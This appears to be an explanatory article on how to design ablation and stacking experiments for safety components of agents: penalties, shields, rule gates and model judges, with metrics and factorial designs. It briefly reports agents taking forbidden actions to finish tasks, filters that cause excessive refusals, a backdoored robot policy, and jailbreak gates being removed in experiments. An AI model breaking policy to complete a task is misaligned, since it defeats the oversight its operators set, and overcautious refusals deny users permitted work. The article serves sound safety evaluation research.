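# Ablation and stacking of safety components in agents: how to tell which help and which harm

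## What is an ablation of safety components?

An ablation is an experiment in which researchers remove one part from a working system and measure what changes. The part can be a safety component of an artificial agent, such as a penalty that discourages dangerous actions during training or a filter that blocks them after training. The experiment tests whether that component makes the agent safer, reduces the useful work the agent does, or has no detectable effect.

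Developers often fit several such components to one agent, and some of the literature advises it. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025), for example, recommends pairing a strict filter on the finished agent's actions with milder shaping during training. A good safety record then reflects the combined effect of all the components. One component may account for nearly all of it, or one may make the agent worse while another compensates. The record alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so someone has to switch components off and see what changes.

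### The agent and its training

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that acts in an environment step by step. At each step it receives a description of the current situation (the state), picks an action, and gets back a number, the reward, together with the next state. Its policy is the rule by which it picks: a mapping from states to actions, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) defines it, which in practice usually assigns a probability to each available action. An episode is one trial from a starting state to an end state, such as one delivery by a robot. The return is the sum of the rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

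G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the policy to make the expected return as high as possible, so an agent can learn to pass up a mediocre reward now for a bigger one later.

The return includes only what the reward measures. If a robot earns reward for speed and loses none for brushing past a person, training will favour brushing past people. Most of the components below exist because the reward can leave out safety concerns like this one.

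A training run produces one agent from scratch. It involves many random choices, such as the network's starting values and the actions the agent tries, and a single number, the seed, determines them all. The same training procedure with a different seed produces a different agent. An evaluation episode is one trial of an agent whose training is over, so even a thousand episodes of one agent don't show how agents trained with other seeds would behave.

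This vocabulary roughly fits agents built on language models. The model receives the task and the results so far, generates its next action, often a call to a tool such as a web browser or a file system, and then receives the result. The policy is the model together with its prompt, and an episode is one attempt at one task. Developers of these agents often start from a model someone else has trained, so their experiments may involve no training.

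### Components, stacks and the notation v(S)

A component is a part of an agent or its training that an experimenter can switch on or off, such as a penalty, a shield or a rule. The stack is the set of components that are on. The full stack includes every component, and an agent with no components on is called the bare agent. Ablation means removing a component and measuring what changes. Stacking means starting with the bare agent, adding components one after another, and measuring after each addition.

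(The word "ablation" has another use nearby. Researchers who study the insides of trained networks also ablate, but what they switch off is a piece of the network's internal activity. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) lists the common ways: set the activity to zero, set it to its average, add noise to it, or swap in the activity that a different input produced. A safety component is usually a coarser thing, a penalty term or a filter that an engineer added on purpose and can name.)

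Let S be a set of components, and write v(S) for the average score of the agent when exactly those components are on. The average runs over evaluation episodes and, where the components take part in training, over training runs with different seeds as well. The effect of adding component i to S is then

v(S with i) − v(S)

If a higher score is better, a positive difference means that i helps and a negative one means that it harms. Both terms must use the same tasks, scoring and amount of training, or the difference will include effects other than the component's.

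The formula defines the effect of component i only relative to S, the other components present, which readers of ablation tables tend to forget. S contains every other component when an experimenter ablates i from the full stack, and is empty when i is the first component in a stacking experiment. Because effects may not be additive, a component can look valuable in one comparison and useless in the other even when both experiments are done correctly.

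### Components that shape learning, and components that act at run time

Some safety components act during training. The simplest is a penalty, which lowers the reward whenever the agent does something dangerous. A cost constraint instead records danger as a cost, separate from the reward, and the agent is trained to maximize return while keeping its expected cost under a limit. The Lagrangian method, a common way to do this, turns the cost back into a penalty but adjusts the penalty's weight during training, raising it when the cost is over the limit and lowering it when the cost is under.

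As *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) points out about constrained learning, penalties and cost constraints limit an agent's average behaviour across its training situations, but do not directly prevent a momentary violation once the agent is in use. A shield, by contrast, is a filter outside the policy that restricts the agent's actions or corrects bad ones, typically to enforce a formal specification of what must never happen.

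*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) describes several ways to build such a filter. Some filters simulate the system forward to check an action before it happens, some smoothly slow the agent's approach to the edge of a known safe region, and some calculate the largest possible safe region and then keep the agent from leaving it. Developers can run any of these during training, after it, or both. A filter used during training affects the policy the agent learns, because the agent never experiences what the blocked actions would have led to. Adding the same filter to a finished agent leaves its policy unchanged.

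The components that act only at run time are easiest to see in language-model agents:

- A rule gate is an ordinary program that checks each tool call against fixed conditions, for instance that no command may delete files outside one folder.
- A model judge is a second language model that reads the proposed call, and perhaps the conversation behind it, and approves or rejects it.
- Written rules in the prompt are instructions such as "ask before sending money".

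The written rules change what the model is likely to propose but don't block anything, whereas a gate or a judge controls what happens to the proposal. But an experimenter can delete the rules from the prompt and run the same model again, so they can be ablated just as the gate and the judge can.

According to *Guardian* (2025), the classic surveys of safe reinforcement learning separate methods that modify the objective (costs, penalties) from methods that modify which actions the agent may try (shields). That division is useful for choosing a method, but for an ablation it matters more when a component acts, because that determines how much work the experiment takes and what the result means. A rule gate can be switched off in a moment, while finding out how an agent would have behaved without its penalty takes another training run, probably several.

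The advice to combine hard and soft safety techniques is reasonable. The review of Lyapunov and barrier methods places these techniques on a scale from hard (no violations allowed) to soft (violations allowed but penalized). Hard filters suit cases where a single violation, such as a collision, is catastrophic, but they need an accurate model of the system and make it behave conservatively. Soft penalties suit exploration in simulation, where a violation does no lasting harm. The two complement each other in theory, but whether they do in a particular agent has to be tested.

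### Where the method comes from

Ablation began as a surgical method. Biologists have removed or destroyed tissue to learn its function for more than two hundred years, according to *Ablation of a Robot's Brain* (2018). If an animal with a damaged region can no longer do something, the region probably plays a part in doing it, though it may not do it alone. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (Meyes, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes experiments on cats in which destroying a particular layer of neurons in the visual cortex revealed its role in the development of ocular dominance, the preference of visual cells for one eye over the other.

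Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, extended the word "ablation" to computer systems in a 1975 tutorial on speech understanding systems, which combined many modules of knowledge. Hütten, Hölken and colleagues (2025), in *Detection Transformers Under the Knife*, summarise his reasoning that removing a module and observing the change in performance could reveal how the system works inside. Engineers often don't know this even about systems they built themselves, as Hütten and colleagues' own experiments illustrate.

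In a study of a network that finds objects in images, researchers first used published design experiments on the network to predict which parts would matter most. They expected damage to the attention layers of the decoder (the later stage, which produces the detections) to hurt most and damage to those of the encoder (the earlier stage, which processes the image) to hurt least. They then set randomly chosen weights in each part to zero, with a hundred random selections at each level of damage. The encoder mattered most, and zeroing half of its targeted weights lowered the network's score for locating objects by 39 percentage points. Damage to one of the decoder's two kinds of attention had almost no effect.

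Meyes and colleagues found equally uneven contributions in a much smaller network that recognises handwritten digits. Its first hidden layer had 20 units, all built the same way. Removing one of them lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while removing another lowered it by 1.4.

Both experiments damaged the inside of a trained network, so their results don't apply directly to penalties and shields. The warning about predicting a component's contribution from a design diagram still applies. Hütten and colleagues observe that deep learning researchers often run ablations to justify a design after the fact, by showing that their new module brings a measurable benefit. A developer who has just built a new shield faces the same temptation.

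Medicine and psychology independently developed nearly the same experiment for treatments that combine several parts. *Component Analyses Using Single-Subject Experimental Designs* (Ward-Horner and Sturmey, 2010) uses the name "component analysis" for a systematic assessment of the parts. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* (Watkins and Newbold, 2020) distinguishes dismantling studies from additive studies. Dismantling studies correspond to ablation and compare the full treatment with a version that lacks at least one part. Additive studies correspond to stacking and add a part to an existing treatment.

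Their main example is a trial of cognitive behavioural therapy for depression by Jacobson and colleagues. One group of patients received all three parts of the therapy: behavioural activation (roughly, getting patients to take up activities again), exercises to change negative automatic thoughts, and work on deeper beliefs. Another group received the first two parts, and a third received behavioural activation alone. The trial found no significant difference between the groups, and some observers concluded that behavioural activation is enough by itself.

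Watkins and Newbold object that every group received behavioural activation. In the notation above, the trial could therefore estimate v(activation with thought exercises) − v(activation), but not what activation itself contributes. It also had only 50 patients in each group, and Watkins and Newbold cite an estimate that detecting the smallest worthwhile difference would take 274. So the trial leaves open both whether the extra parts help a little and whether activation helps at all. A short ablation table for an agent can leave the same two questions open about its components.

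In psychology, Dallery, Cassidy and Raiff (2013) warn in *Single-Case Experimental Designs to Evaluate Novel Technology-Based Health Interventions* that withdrawing a component is of limited use when it has already produced a lasting change, such as a new skill. The patient keeps the skill after the lessons stop. Similarly, deleting a penalty from the code doesn't remove the caution a trained policy has already learned from that penalty.

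All of these experiments require a system that still runs when the part is missing. Engineers use the term graceful degradation for a system that gets worse as it loses parts but doesn't collapse. Many early AI programs couldn't run with a part missing, so their builders had to substitute a cruder one, such as an exhaustive search in place of a clever one. Safety components tend to be easier to remove, since developers usually add them to an agent that could already act. If a rule gate is removed, for example, the tool calls go through without it. It is still worth checking that the agent runs, because an agent that crashes at its first step breaks no safety rules, and a careless experimenter could record the crash as a perfect safety score.

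### An invented robot

A small made-up case helps to keep the definitions apart. Picture a robot that carries loads across a floor where people also walk. It earns reward for deliveries, and its developers have three components to choose from:

- E, the hazard estimator, takes the current state s and a candidate action a and returns an estimate of the risk, E(s, a).
- P, the penalty, subtracts that risk from the reward during training. The robot learns from r − λE(s, a) in place of r, where the weight λ sets how heavily risk counts against deliveries.
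- H, the shield, compares the estimated risk of each action with a limit. If E(s, a) is above the limit, H overrides the action with a safe one, such as braking.

P is one of the components that shape learning. The shield, H, can be either kind, depending on whether the developers have it on during training or add it to the finished robot. Ablating H from the full stack means comparing v(E, P, H) with v(E, P). Stacking in the order E, P, H means measuring the bare robot, then v(E), v(E, P) and v(E, P, H). The last stacking step is the same comparison as the ablation of H. The step for P differs from the ablation of P, because stacking adds P to a robot without H, while ablation removes P from a robot that has H.

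P and H both need E, but without either of them, nothing in the robot uses the numbers E produces. The robot with E alone should therefore behave just like the bare robot, and any measured difference between v(E) and the bare robot's score comes from chance or a bug.

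## Which measures show that a component helps or harms?

A component's effect, v(S with i) − v(S), can be positive or negative depending on what the score v measures. Suppose an agent completes its task in 80 of 100 episodes and breaks a safety constraint in 10. After an engineer adds a component, the agent completes the task in 74 of 100 episodes and breaks a constraint in 4. The component harms if v is the success rate, which falls from 80% to 74%, but helps if v is the share of episodes without a violation, which rises from 90% to 96%.

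Neither answer is wrong, so the experimenter has to report several outcomes from an ablation and decide, preferably before seeing the results, how to combine them to judge whether the component helps or harms.

### Success, violations and safe success

The task success rate is the share of episodes in which the agent completes its task. The violation rate is the share in which it breaks a safety constraint at least once. These two rates don't show whether the violations happened in the episodes that succeeded: a robot that knocks somebody over and then delivers its load adds to both. Safe success, the share of episodes in which the agent completes the task without any violation, does show it:

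safe success = success − (episodes with both a success and a violation)

The success and violation rates alone don't determine the rate of safe success, meaning success without a violation. With the component on, the invented agent succeeds in 74% of episodes and commits a violation in 4%. Its safe success rate is 74% if every violation fell in a failed episode, and 70% if every violation fell in a successful one. By the same reasoning, the rate without the component is between 70% and 80%. The component may therefore have raised safe success by up to 4 points or lowered it by up to 10. To find out which, the experimenter has to record both outcomes for every episode and count the safe successes.

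Gao, Guo and colleagues (2026) report all three measures in *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds*. They built E-Ledger, a harness (the software around a language model that manages its tools, memory and checks) for office work such as handling incidents and reassigning equipment. One component, code approval, is a rule gate compiled from the organisation's written policies. It can allow an action, block it, or request more information first.

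On 20 test tasks with GLM-5.3-Flash, the full harness completed 80%, followed policy in 95%, and did both in 75%. Without code approval, it still completed 80%, but it followed policy in 90% and did both in 70%. An experimenter who measured only completion would have concluded that code approval had no effect.

The agent completed 16 of the 20 tasks with or without the gate, but it broke policy in one task with the gate and in two without it. Judging by the safe completion figures, it also completed every task in which it broke policy. This fits Gao and colleagues' explanation that the model will sometimes take a forbidden action to finish. But the gate's entire measured effect was one task out of 20, so the result is weak evidence that the gate works. It is more useful as an example of how policy violations can change while the completion rate stays the same.

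They also compared a bare agent with an early version of the whole harness. With GPT-5.6-Terra, the harness raised policy safety from 75% to 100% but lowered completion from 55% to 35%. Safe completion was 35% with and without the harness. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the same harness raised safe completion from 25% to 50%.

An ablation's result also depends on how the benchmark defines success. Some of these tasks cannot be completed without breaking policy, and Gao and colleagues count a correct refusal of such a task as a completion. Counting it as a failure would penalise the more careful agent. Changing how a benchmark scores escalations to a human can also reverse an ablation's conclusion.

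### Severity and the cost of running

A violation rate counts a brief touch and a long collision as the same event, which can be misleading. *SafeDojo* (2026), a study of safe training for robot arms, contains an example. It compares several ways of keeping a simulated arm from hitting obstacles, including AEGIS, a shield added to a finished policy. It also tests the same policy without the shield.

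On one task, moving a bowl from a cabinet to a plate, the shield raised the share of collision-free episodes from 24% to 66%. The average time in contact with an obstacle also rose, from 21.7 to 47.7 simulation steps per episode. Dividing by the share of episodes that had a collision gives the average severity of one:

- without the shield, 21.7 / 0.76 ≈ 28.5 steps
- with the shield, 47.7 / 0.34 ≈ 140 steps

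So collisions became rarer but lasted about five times as long. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the contact does to the obstacle, which step counts can't show because they don't measure force. For an agent that handles files or payments, a severity measure might be the number of files lost or the amount of money sent to the wrong place.

Components also take time, computation or money to run. E-Ledger's early version multiplied the cost of model use by 1.7 to 2.3, depending on the model. For GPT-5.6-Terra, the cost rose from $1.36 to $2.78, and since safe completion didn't change, each safely completed task cost about twice as much. A developer may well accept that in exchange for an agent that stopped breaking policy, but can only make that choice if the results table includes the cost.

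### An agent that does nothing breaks few rules

The invented delivery robot could avoid every collision by staying parked. A component can have a less extreme and less obvious version of this effect if it ends episodes early, refuses tasks or leaves the agent stuck. Each of these reduces the agent's exposure, meaning its opportunities to break a rule, so the violation rate may fall only because the agent does less.

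Something like this seems to have happened with the AEGIS shield. Across the 16 tasks in the training setting of *SafeDojo*, the shield raised the average share of collision-free episodes from 63.9% to 81.5% but lowered average safe success from 39.0% to 28.5%. On a long task of placing a mug and a pudding, the shielded arm had no collisions but never completed the task. Without the shield, the arm avoided collisions in 86% of episodes and completed the task safely in 36%.

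The usual remedy is to divide violations by some measure of activity, such as episodes or steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent takes 50,000 steps over 100 episodes and commits 10 violations. With a new component that often stops it early, it takes only 10,000 steps over 100 episodes and commits 4 violations. Violations per episode fall from 0.10 to 0.04, but violations per thousand steps rise from 0.2 to 0.4, so the agent commits violations twice as often per step.

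Steps are a poor denominator for an agent that idles, though. The shielded arm in the mug-and-pudding task used an average of exactly 500 steps, apparently the time limit, so it looks perfectly safe per step as well. And if an agent refuses tasks, the useful denominator is the number it attempted. Four violations in 100 assigned tasks are less impressive if the agent attempted only 40 of them, because it then violated in 10% of its attempts. (Rare violations bring the further problem that any of these rates needs a great many episodes.)

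Dividing by activity still doesn't help if the agent never reaches the dangerous situations. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) describes this problem in robot policies retrained not to perform a forbidden task, such as turning on a stove. Some of these policies never turned the stove on when they controlled the robot from the start. The researchers then let the original policy begin the task and handed control to the retrained one partway through. The same retrained policies turned the stove on in nearly all episodes after an early handover, and in all of them after a handover halfway through.

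This handover is a good general way to control exposure. Each variant starts from the same set of risky states, so a variant can't look safe merely because it avoids reaching them. Ordinary episodes are still needed, since avoiding risky states is also valuable.

### Ablations in which safety and usefulness come apart

Liu and colleagues also propose a training method, SAFI, with two parts. The first trains the robot to hold still and keep its grip in every state of a forbidden task. The second trains it to continue imitating the original actions on permitted tasks. Training minimises the sum of the two errors, and the ablation drops one error term at a time. The researchers ran the ablation on two groups of simulated tasks, Spatial and Object, and measured how often the robot finished the forbidden task after a handover and how often it succeeded at the permitted ones.

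| Training | Forbidden task finished (Spatial / Object) | Permitted tasks completed (Spatial / Object) |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 3.4% / 0.3% | 96.9% / 93.1% |
| Without holding still | 99.7% / 100.0% | 98.3% / 96.7% |
| Without permitted tasks | 0.0% / 0.3% | 0.0% / 0.0% |

Dropping the second part leaves a robot that can't do the permitted tasks. Measuring only the forbidden task would miss this and make the part look useless or even slightly harmful, because dropping it lowers the Spatial figure from 3.4% to zero. The evaluation used 40 episodes per forbidden task at each handover point and 10 for each of nine permitted tasks, which is enough to establish differences this large for these particular policies. Liu and colleagues used one fixed training seed, so how much a second training run would differ is unknown.

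Defining safety as not finishing a forbidden task is also questionable. In a separate test, the robot carried a planted backdoor, a hidden flaw that made it pursue an attacker's goal. One competing method trained the robot away from demonstrations of that goal, which reduced the attack's success from 87.5% to zero. But physical incidents, such as dropping objects or knocking them over, stayed about as common, at 37.5% of episodes before the training and 40% after.

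*SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder split in a safeguard for language-model agents. The safeguard runs on the server that supplies an agent with tools. It predicts the result of the agent's next call, blocks the call if the result looks unsafe, and hides tools that could cause harm on the following step. One ablated component is a reward used to train this filter. The reward accounts for both unsafe tools left in and safe tools taken out, and gives partial credit for a nearly correct selection. The variant without it treats a selection that misses one unsafe tool as a complete failure.

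The researchers tested both versions on 176 harmful and 176 benign requests from the AgentHarm benchmark. The score on harmful requests, where lower is safer, was 0.19 with either reward. Removing partial credit lowered the score on benign requests from 0.69 to 0.59. Wang and colleagues suggest that the all-or-nothing reward pushes the filter towards extreme caution. Another ablation in the same table left out the final stage of training, in which the filter learns by reinforcement. This raised the harm score to 0.36 and left the benign score at 0.69. Each ablation changed only one of the two scores, so measuring only the other would have missed its effect.

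A safety component can also make an agent more useful, as an ablation in *SafeDojo* shows. The paper's own method trains the robot inside a learned video simulator, under a safety constraint that penalizes predicted collisions with an adaptive weight. On the single task chosen for the ablation, the full method reached 60% task success and 48% safe success. Without the safety constraint, task success fell to 40% and safe success to 34%. *SafeDojo* suggests that collisions block the arm, loosen its grip or push the target object away, so reckless shortcuts often fail to complete the task.

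Making the weight fixed instead of adaptive raised task success by 8 points, to 68%, but lowered safe success by 2 points, to 46%, so whether the adaptive weight helps depends on the measure. Neither difference is strong evidence, because on the same task, changing only the weight's starting value from 0.1 to 0.2 raised task success from 46% to 74%, a bigger change than removing the constraint produced.

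In these figures, the choice of denominator also affects whether the constraint appears to help. With the constraint, 20% of successes involved a collision (12 of every 60), compared with 15% without it (6 of every 40). Per successful episode, the constraint therefore appears to make the robot less safe, even though it raises safe success by 14 points. This happens because the constraint changes which episodes succeed, so the two percentages describe different groups of episodes. Measuring safe success over all episodes avoids this problem.

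### Three ways to reach a verdict

The least controversial rule is dominance, because it doesn't require deciding how much a violation matters relative to a completed task. One stack dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. SafeMCP's partial-credit reward passes this test on AgentHarm because it improves the benign score and leaves the harm score unchanged.

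Dominance can't settle any trade-off, including the invented component's 6 fewer violations and 6 fewer successes. It also becomes rarer as more measures are added. On the two main scores, SafeMCP with its final training stage dominates the version without it, with 0.19 against 0.36 for harm and 0.69 each for benign requests. But on a second, stricter benign score, the version without the final stage leads by 0.38 to 0.36. Strictly, neither version then dominates, though the difference could easily be noise. It makes sense to agree beforehand on how small a difference to ignore.

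A second rule sets a limit on violations and picks the stack with the best task score among those that respect it. For the invented agent:

- With a limit of 5%, only the version with the component qualifies, so the component is necessary.
- With a limit of 10%, both versions qualify, and the one without the component wins by 80% to 74%.
- With a limit of 3%, neither is acceptable.

This works well when the limit comes from an outside source, such as a regulation, and badly when the experimenter picks it after seeing the results. The limit should also apply to violations measured in the evaluation, not just to a training method's own estimate. SafeDojo's training kept the predicted collision cost at 0.101, well under the limit of 0.2, but the paper cautions that this doesn't establish that the robot meets the constraint in use. In the main results for the same task, the trained robot still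 collided in 28% of episodes.

The third rule is a weighted score, such as success minus w times violations. For the invented agent it gives

without the component: 80 − 10w

with the component: 74 − 4w

The difference is 6w − 6, so the component helps only if w exceeds 1, meaning that avoiding one violation is worth giving up more than one success. The value of w might be far below 1 for a violation such as an untidy file name, and would be far above 1 for an injury. In general, the break-even weight is the loss in success divided by the fall in violations. If an ablation reports it, readers can compare it with the weight they would give a violation.

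A plain average of safety and utility is also a weighted score, with equal weights left unstated. Wang and colleagues compare existing safeguards on ToolEmu, a benchmark where agents can cause harm by misunderstanding vague instructions. For an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the safeguard AgentMonitor raised the safety score from 0.63 to 0.89 and lowered the utility score from 0.54 to 0.28. Both scores changed by 0.26, so the break-even weight is 1, as in the invented example, and the average barely changes. The paper's second combined score, Libra, tends to be lower when safety and utility are far apart, and it falls from 0.58 to 0.48.

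RL-Guard, another safeguard in that table, has a higher average than no safeguard (0.67 against 0.58) but a slightly lower Libra score (0.57 against 0.58). A reader who sees only one of these scores could be confidently wrong about RL-Guard. Its separate safety and utility scores, 0.94 and 0.39, are more informative than either the average or the Libra score.

### Risks that the component was not built to reduce

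All of these rules depend on which harms someone chose to measure. Developers test a defence against the risk it targets, but it may also affect other risks. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (Meng, Cong and colleagues, 2025) looked for such side effects in 32 language models, each with a defence against one category of risk (safety, fairness or privacy). It compared each defended model with its undefended original on six measures from the other two categories. This left 166 comparisons after excluding 26 where the risk was already close to zero without the defence.

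In 128 of the 166 tests (77.1%), the other risk changed by a statistically significant amount. It got worse in 83 cases and better in 45. At the usual 5% threshold, chance would produce about eight significant results in 166 tests, so it probably doesn't explain the overall finding. However, some changes are tiny (one is a relative decrease of 1.9%), and the direction can depend on the model. One defence raised a measure of privacy risk by 28.3% in a small Llama model but lowered it by 8.9% in a larger one.

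An ablation that uses only a weak test can miss the side effect altogether. Direct requests for private information showed no change in leakage for a version of the model Mistral trained to unlearn harmful responses. But when Meng and colleagues used prompts designed to extract memorised email addresses, leakage was 60.1% higher than in the original model.

The percentages come from language models answering prompts, so they may not carry over to agents that use tools. The five repetitions of each comparison varied only the random choices made during text generation, and each defended model came from a single training run.

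Meng and colleagues checked whether any additional training would have had the same effect. For four cases in which a risk had risen, they instead gave the original model a similar amount of training on school mathematics problems. The risk fell in two cases. In the other two, it rose by about a third as much as it had with the defence, so some of the apparent harm in those two cases may come from further training of any kind.

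## Which combinations should be run, and in what order?

With n components there are up to 2ⁿ possible stacks, which means 8 for three components, 32 for five and 1,024 for ten. If each stack needs several training runs, few developers can test them all. Developers can narrow the choice by first ruling out stacks in which a component lacks something it needs to work.

### Dependency graphs and feasible subsets

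The experimenter starts by listing which other components each one needs to work. Drawing an arrow from each component to those that need it gives a dependency graph. The invented robot's graph has two arrows, from the hazard estimator E to the penalty P and from E to the shield H.

A set of components is a feasible subset if it contains everything that each of its members needs. Five of the robot's eight subsets are feasible:

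- no components (the bare robot)
- E
- E and P
- E and H
- E, P and H

The other three are P alone, H alone, and P with H. In each, a component has no risk estimates to work with.

The graph also limits the order. In stacking, a component goes in only after everything it needs, so the robot's components can go in only as E, P, H or E, H, P. The choice between these two orders can affect how much credit P and H each get. In ablation the order is reversed, so P and H have to come out before E.

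Removing E alone from the full stack breaks this rule, and the program may give no warning. The effect depends on the value the code uses when it has no estimate. If that value is zero, P subtracts nothing and no action exceeds H's limit, so deleting one component has disabled all three. The measured difference is then v(E, P, H) − v(bare robot), and a table that labels it "effect of E" is wrong. If the fallback value is high, H overrides every action, so the robot stays parked and has no collisions.

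Agents built on language models can have the same problem. Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, describe a safety layer between a language model and a company's client-management software. The layer hides every action the current user isn't permitted to perform. It also hides an action if the permission check produces an error, which is a sensible default in normal use. But an ablation that accidentally deleted the user data behind those checks could leave the agent with no actions, and therefore no violations.

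The stack with E alone is worth running to check the experiment, since it should perform the same as the bare robot. Their scores can differ by chance even with the same seed, because training E may use up random numbers that the policy would otherwise have received. A bug can also make them differ. For instance, if E and the policy share part of a network, training E also changes how the robot acts.

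This check can be stricter when runs are exactly repeatable. In *Where Reliability Lives*, Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026) study a simulated mining settlement whose inhabitants are deterministic programs in most of the experiments. For one group of experiments, they added switches that degrade parts of the settlement's rule system, and required that the switches, at their null settings, reproduce the original behaviour exactly on a chosen seed. They found that comparing source code wasn't enough, because two versions could differ only in their compiled behaviour, so some later experiments checked the compiled program as well. Language models that sample their outputs rarely allow an exact match, so experimenters have to compare averages instead.

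Dependencies between components reduce the number of combinations to run. Five independent components have 32 feasible subsets. If four of them need the fifth, as P and H need E, there are 17: the bare agent and the 16 combinations of the four with the fifth switched on. If the five form a chain in which each needs the one before, there are only 6 subsets and one possible stacking order. But in a chain, only the last component can be removed from the full stack on its own.

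### Five designs and their costs

The comparison of the main designs below assumes five independent components and ten training runs per stack, each with a different seed. Ten is a working figure, and the right number depends on how much the runs vary.

| Design | Stacks | Training runs | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one component to the bare agent | 6 | 60 | Each component's effect by itself |
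| Leave one out | 6 | 60 | Each component's effect with the other four on |
| One cumulative sequence | 6 | 60 | Each component's effect on top of those added earlier |
| Half fraction | 16 | 160 | Average effects, if certain interactions are small |
| All subsets | 32 | 320 | Each component's effect in every context |

Testing each component alone on the bare agent suits a developer who has no safeguards yet and can add only one. It can't show whether that safeguard would still be worth having once the others are in place. Removing one component at a time (leave-one-out) suits a developer with a finished stack who wants to know whether any component can be dropped. A leave-one-out effect near zero doesn't show that the component is useless, though, because another component may do the same job once the first is removed.

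The steps of a cumulative sequence add up exactly to v(full stack) − v(bare agent), which isn't generally true of the effects in the other two 60-run designs. This makes a sequence useful for charting progress, but it tests each component in only one context, and a different order could divide the same total differently.

Running every subset of components avoids these blind spots. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) does this on a small scale with language-model agents, though it varies parts of a request rather than safety components. It tests all eight combinations of three parts across 147 behaviours and measures how often each model calls a tool. In six of seven models, including the requested operation made tool calls rarer, and the request with all three parts produced the fewest calls. The exception was Mistral-7B, which called a tool in only 7.5% of cases with none of the parts present;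 adding the operation raised this by 13.6 percentage points. The average over the seven models hides this reversal, so results have to be reported for each model even when every combination has been run.

A component can be tested at several levels, not just on or off. Marsden and colleagues tested a tribunal that decides who sabotaged the mine in their settlement, based on physical tool marks and the inhabitants' stored beliefs. They tested five levels of legibility for the marks, each with and without access to the beliefs. With 11 seeds for each of the ten conditions, this took 110 runs.

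On ten of those seeds, each condition produced 102 verdicts. When the marks were fully legible, the tribunal made 4 false accusations with access to beliefs and none without it. When it could read no marks, it made 60 with access and none without. If Marsden and colleagues had removed the beliefs only under normal conditions, they would have seen a difference of only 4 false accusations.

Even so, an experiment like this covers only the conditions it includes. None of these runs included an eyewitness to the sabotage, the kind of evidence for which beliefs should matter most. When Marsden and colleagues later added a truthful witness and made the marks unreadable, access to beliefs increased the number of correctly named saboteurs in 9 of 11 seeds.

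### Filters that need only one run

In the table, we assume that every stack needs its own training runs. For components that act only at run time, the experimenter can often reuse one trained agent and repeat only the evaluation, and sometimes a single evaluation is enough.

*Cognitive Firewall* (2026) uses four gates to check a conversation with a language model for attacks. To ablate them, it runs each conversation once with blocking disabled and records all four verdicts at every turn. It then reconstructs each variant from the record. For example, with one gate off, the conversation ends at the first turn where any of the other three would have blocked it.

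On one set of single-turn attacks, removing the gate that judges intent lowered containment from 92% to 86%. Removing the gate that checks the model's output raised the success rate of attacks from 2% to 16% on one multi-turn set and from 14% to 32% on another. Removing this gate also lowered unnecessary refusals from 8% to 2%. The same records would be enough to work out the results for all 16 combinations of the four gates, with almost no extra work.

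This shortcut works only if a block ends the conversation. In Sohail and Haider's system, a rejected action returns an error message that lists the missing information, and the model uses the message to try again. In one case, the model resolved an incomplete request in one round with this feedback and in three without it. A recording made with the checks off doesn't show how the conversation would have continued after such feedback, so each stack that includes checks like these needs a new evaluation.

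### Why every run informs every component

An experiment that crosses all the components with one another is called a factorial design. Its usual summary is each component's average effect, which statisticians call the main effect. For component i among five, it is

(average score of the 16 stacks with i) − (average score of the 16 stacks without i)

With five components and ten training runs per stack, testing all 32 combinations takes 320 runs. Each component's average effect is then estimated by comparing the 160 runs that include it with the 160 that don't, so every estimate uses all the runs. Leave-one-out uses only 20 of its 60 runs for each estimate, because it compares the ten runs of the full stack with the ten that lack the component.

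The difference in precision is large. If scores vary between training runs with standard deviation σ, and equally in every stack, then the standard error of an estimated effect is

- leave-one-out: σ√(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 0.45σ
- half fraction: σ√(1/80 + 1/80) ≈ 0.16σ
- all subsets: σ√(1/160 + 1/160) ≈ 0.11σ

Leave-one-out would need 480 runs, 80 for each of its six stacks, to match the precision the half fraction reaches with 160.

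Medical researchers also use these designs because enrolling patients is expensive. *Using the multiphase optimization strategy (MOST) to optimize an HIV care continuum* (Gwadz, Collins and colleagues, 2017) describes a planned trial of five kinds of support for people with HIV, with 512 participants across 16 conditions. The test of each kind of support uses all 512 participants, half in each comparison group. Five separate trials of that size would need 2,560 people.

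Watkins and Newbold apply the idea to the depression trial in which every group received behavioural activation. If the researchers had tested all eight combinations of the therapy's three parts, they could have estimated activation's average effect by comparing the four groups that received it with the four that did not.

An average effect may not be what a developer needs, because it gives equal weight to every stack, including ones nobody would deploy. If a shield raises the score by 10 points in half of the stacks it is added to and lowers it by 10 in the other half, its average effect is zero, even though it would change the score of the stack the developer intends to ship by 10 points in one direction or the other. A leave-one-out comparison on that stack, with plenty of seeds, may be a better use of compute than a factorial. A factorial report should give the score of every stack alongside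 the averages.

The design also requires components that can be switched on and off independently. Gwadz et al. and Watkins and Newbold both recommend choosing components that don't need one another. Engineers often can't choose, but they can usually find a smaller factorial within the feasible subsets. For the robot, this means keeping E on and crossing P with H, which takes four stacks. Ten runs of each make 40 training runs, plus 10 for the bare robot. Engineers can then estimate average effects for P and H but not for E, because the only stack without E is the bare robot.

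### What a fraction gives up

A fractional factorial runs a chosen subset of the possible combinations. For five components, the standard half fraction can consist of the stacks with an odd number of components on: five stacks with one component, ten with three, and one with all five. Each component is on in eight of these stacks and off in the other eight, so each component's average effect can still be estimated.

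With only these 16 stacks, some effects are impossible to tell apart. Component 1 is on exactly when an even number of the other four are on, so its average effect cannot be separated from the interaction among those four. Statisticians call this aliasing. Every other component's average effect is aliased in the same way, and the interaction of any two components is aliased with the interaction among the remaining three. The estimates are trustworthy only if the three-way and four-way interactions are small.

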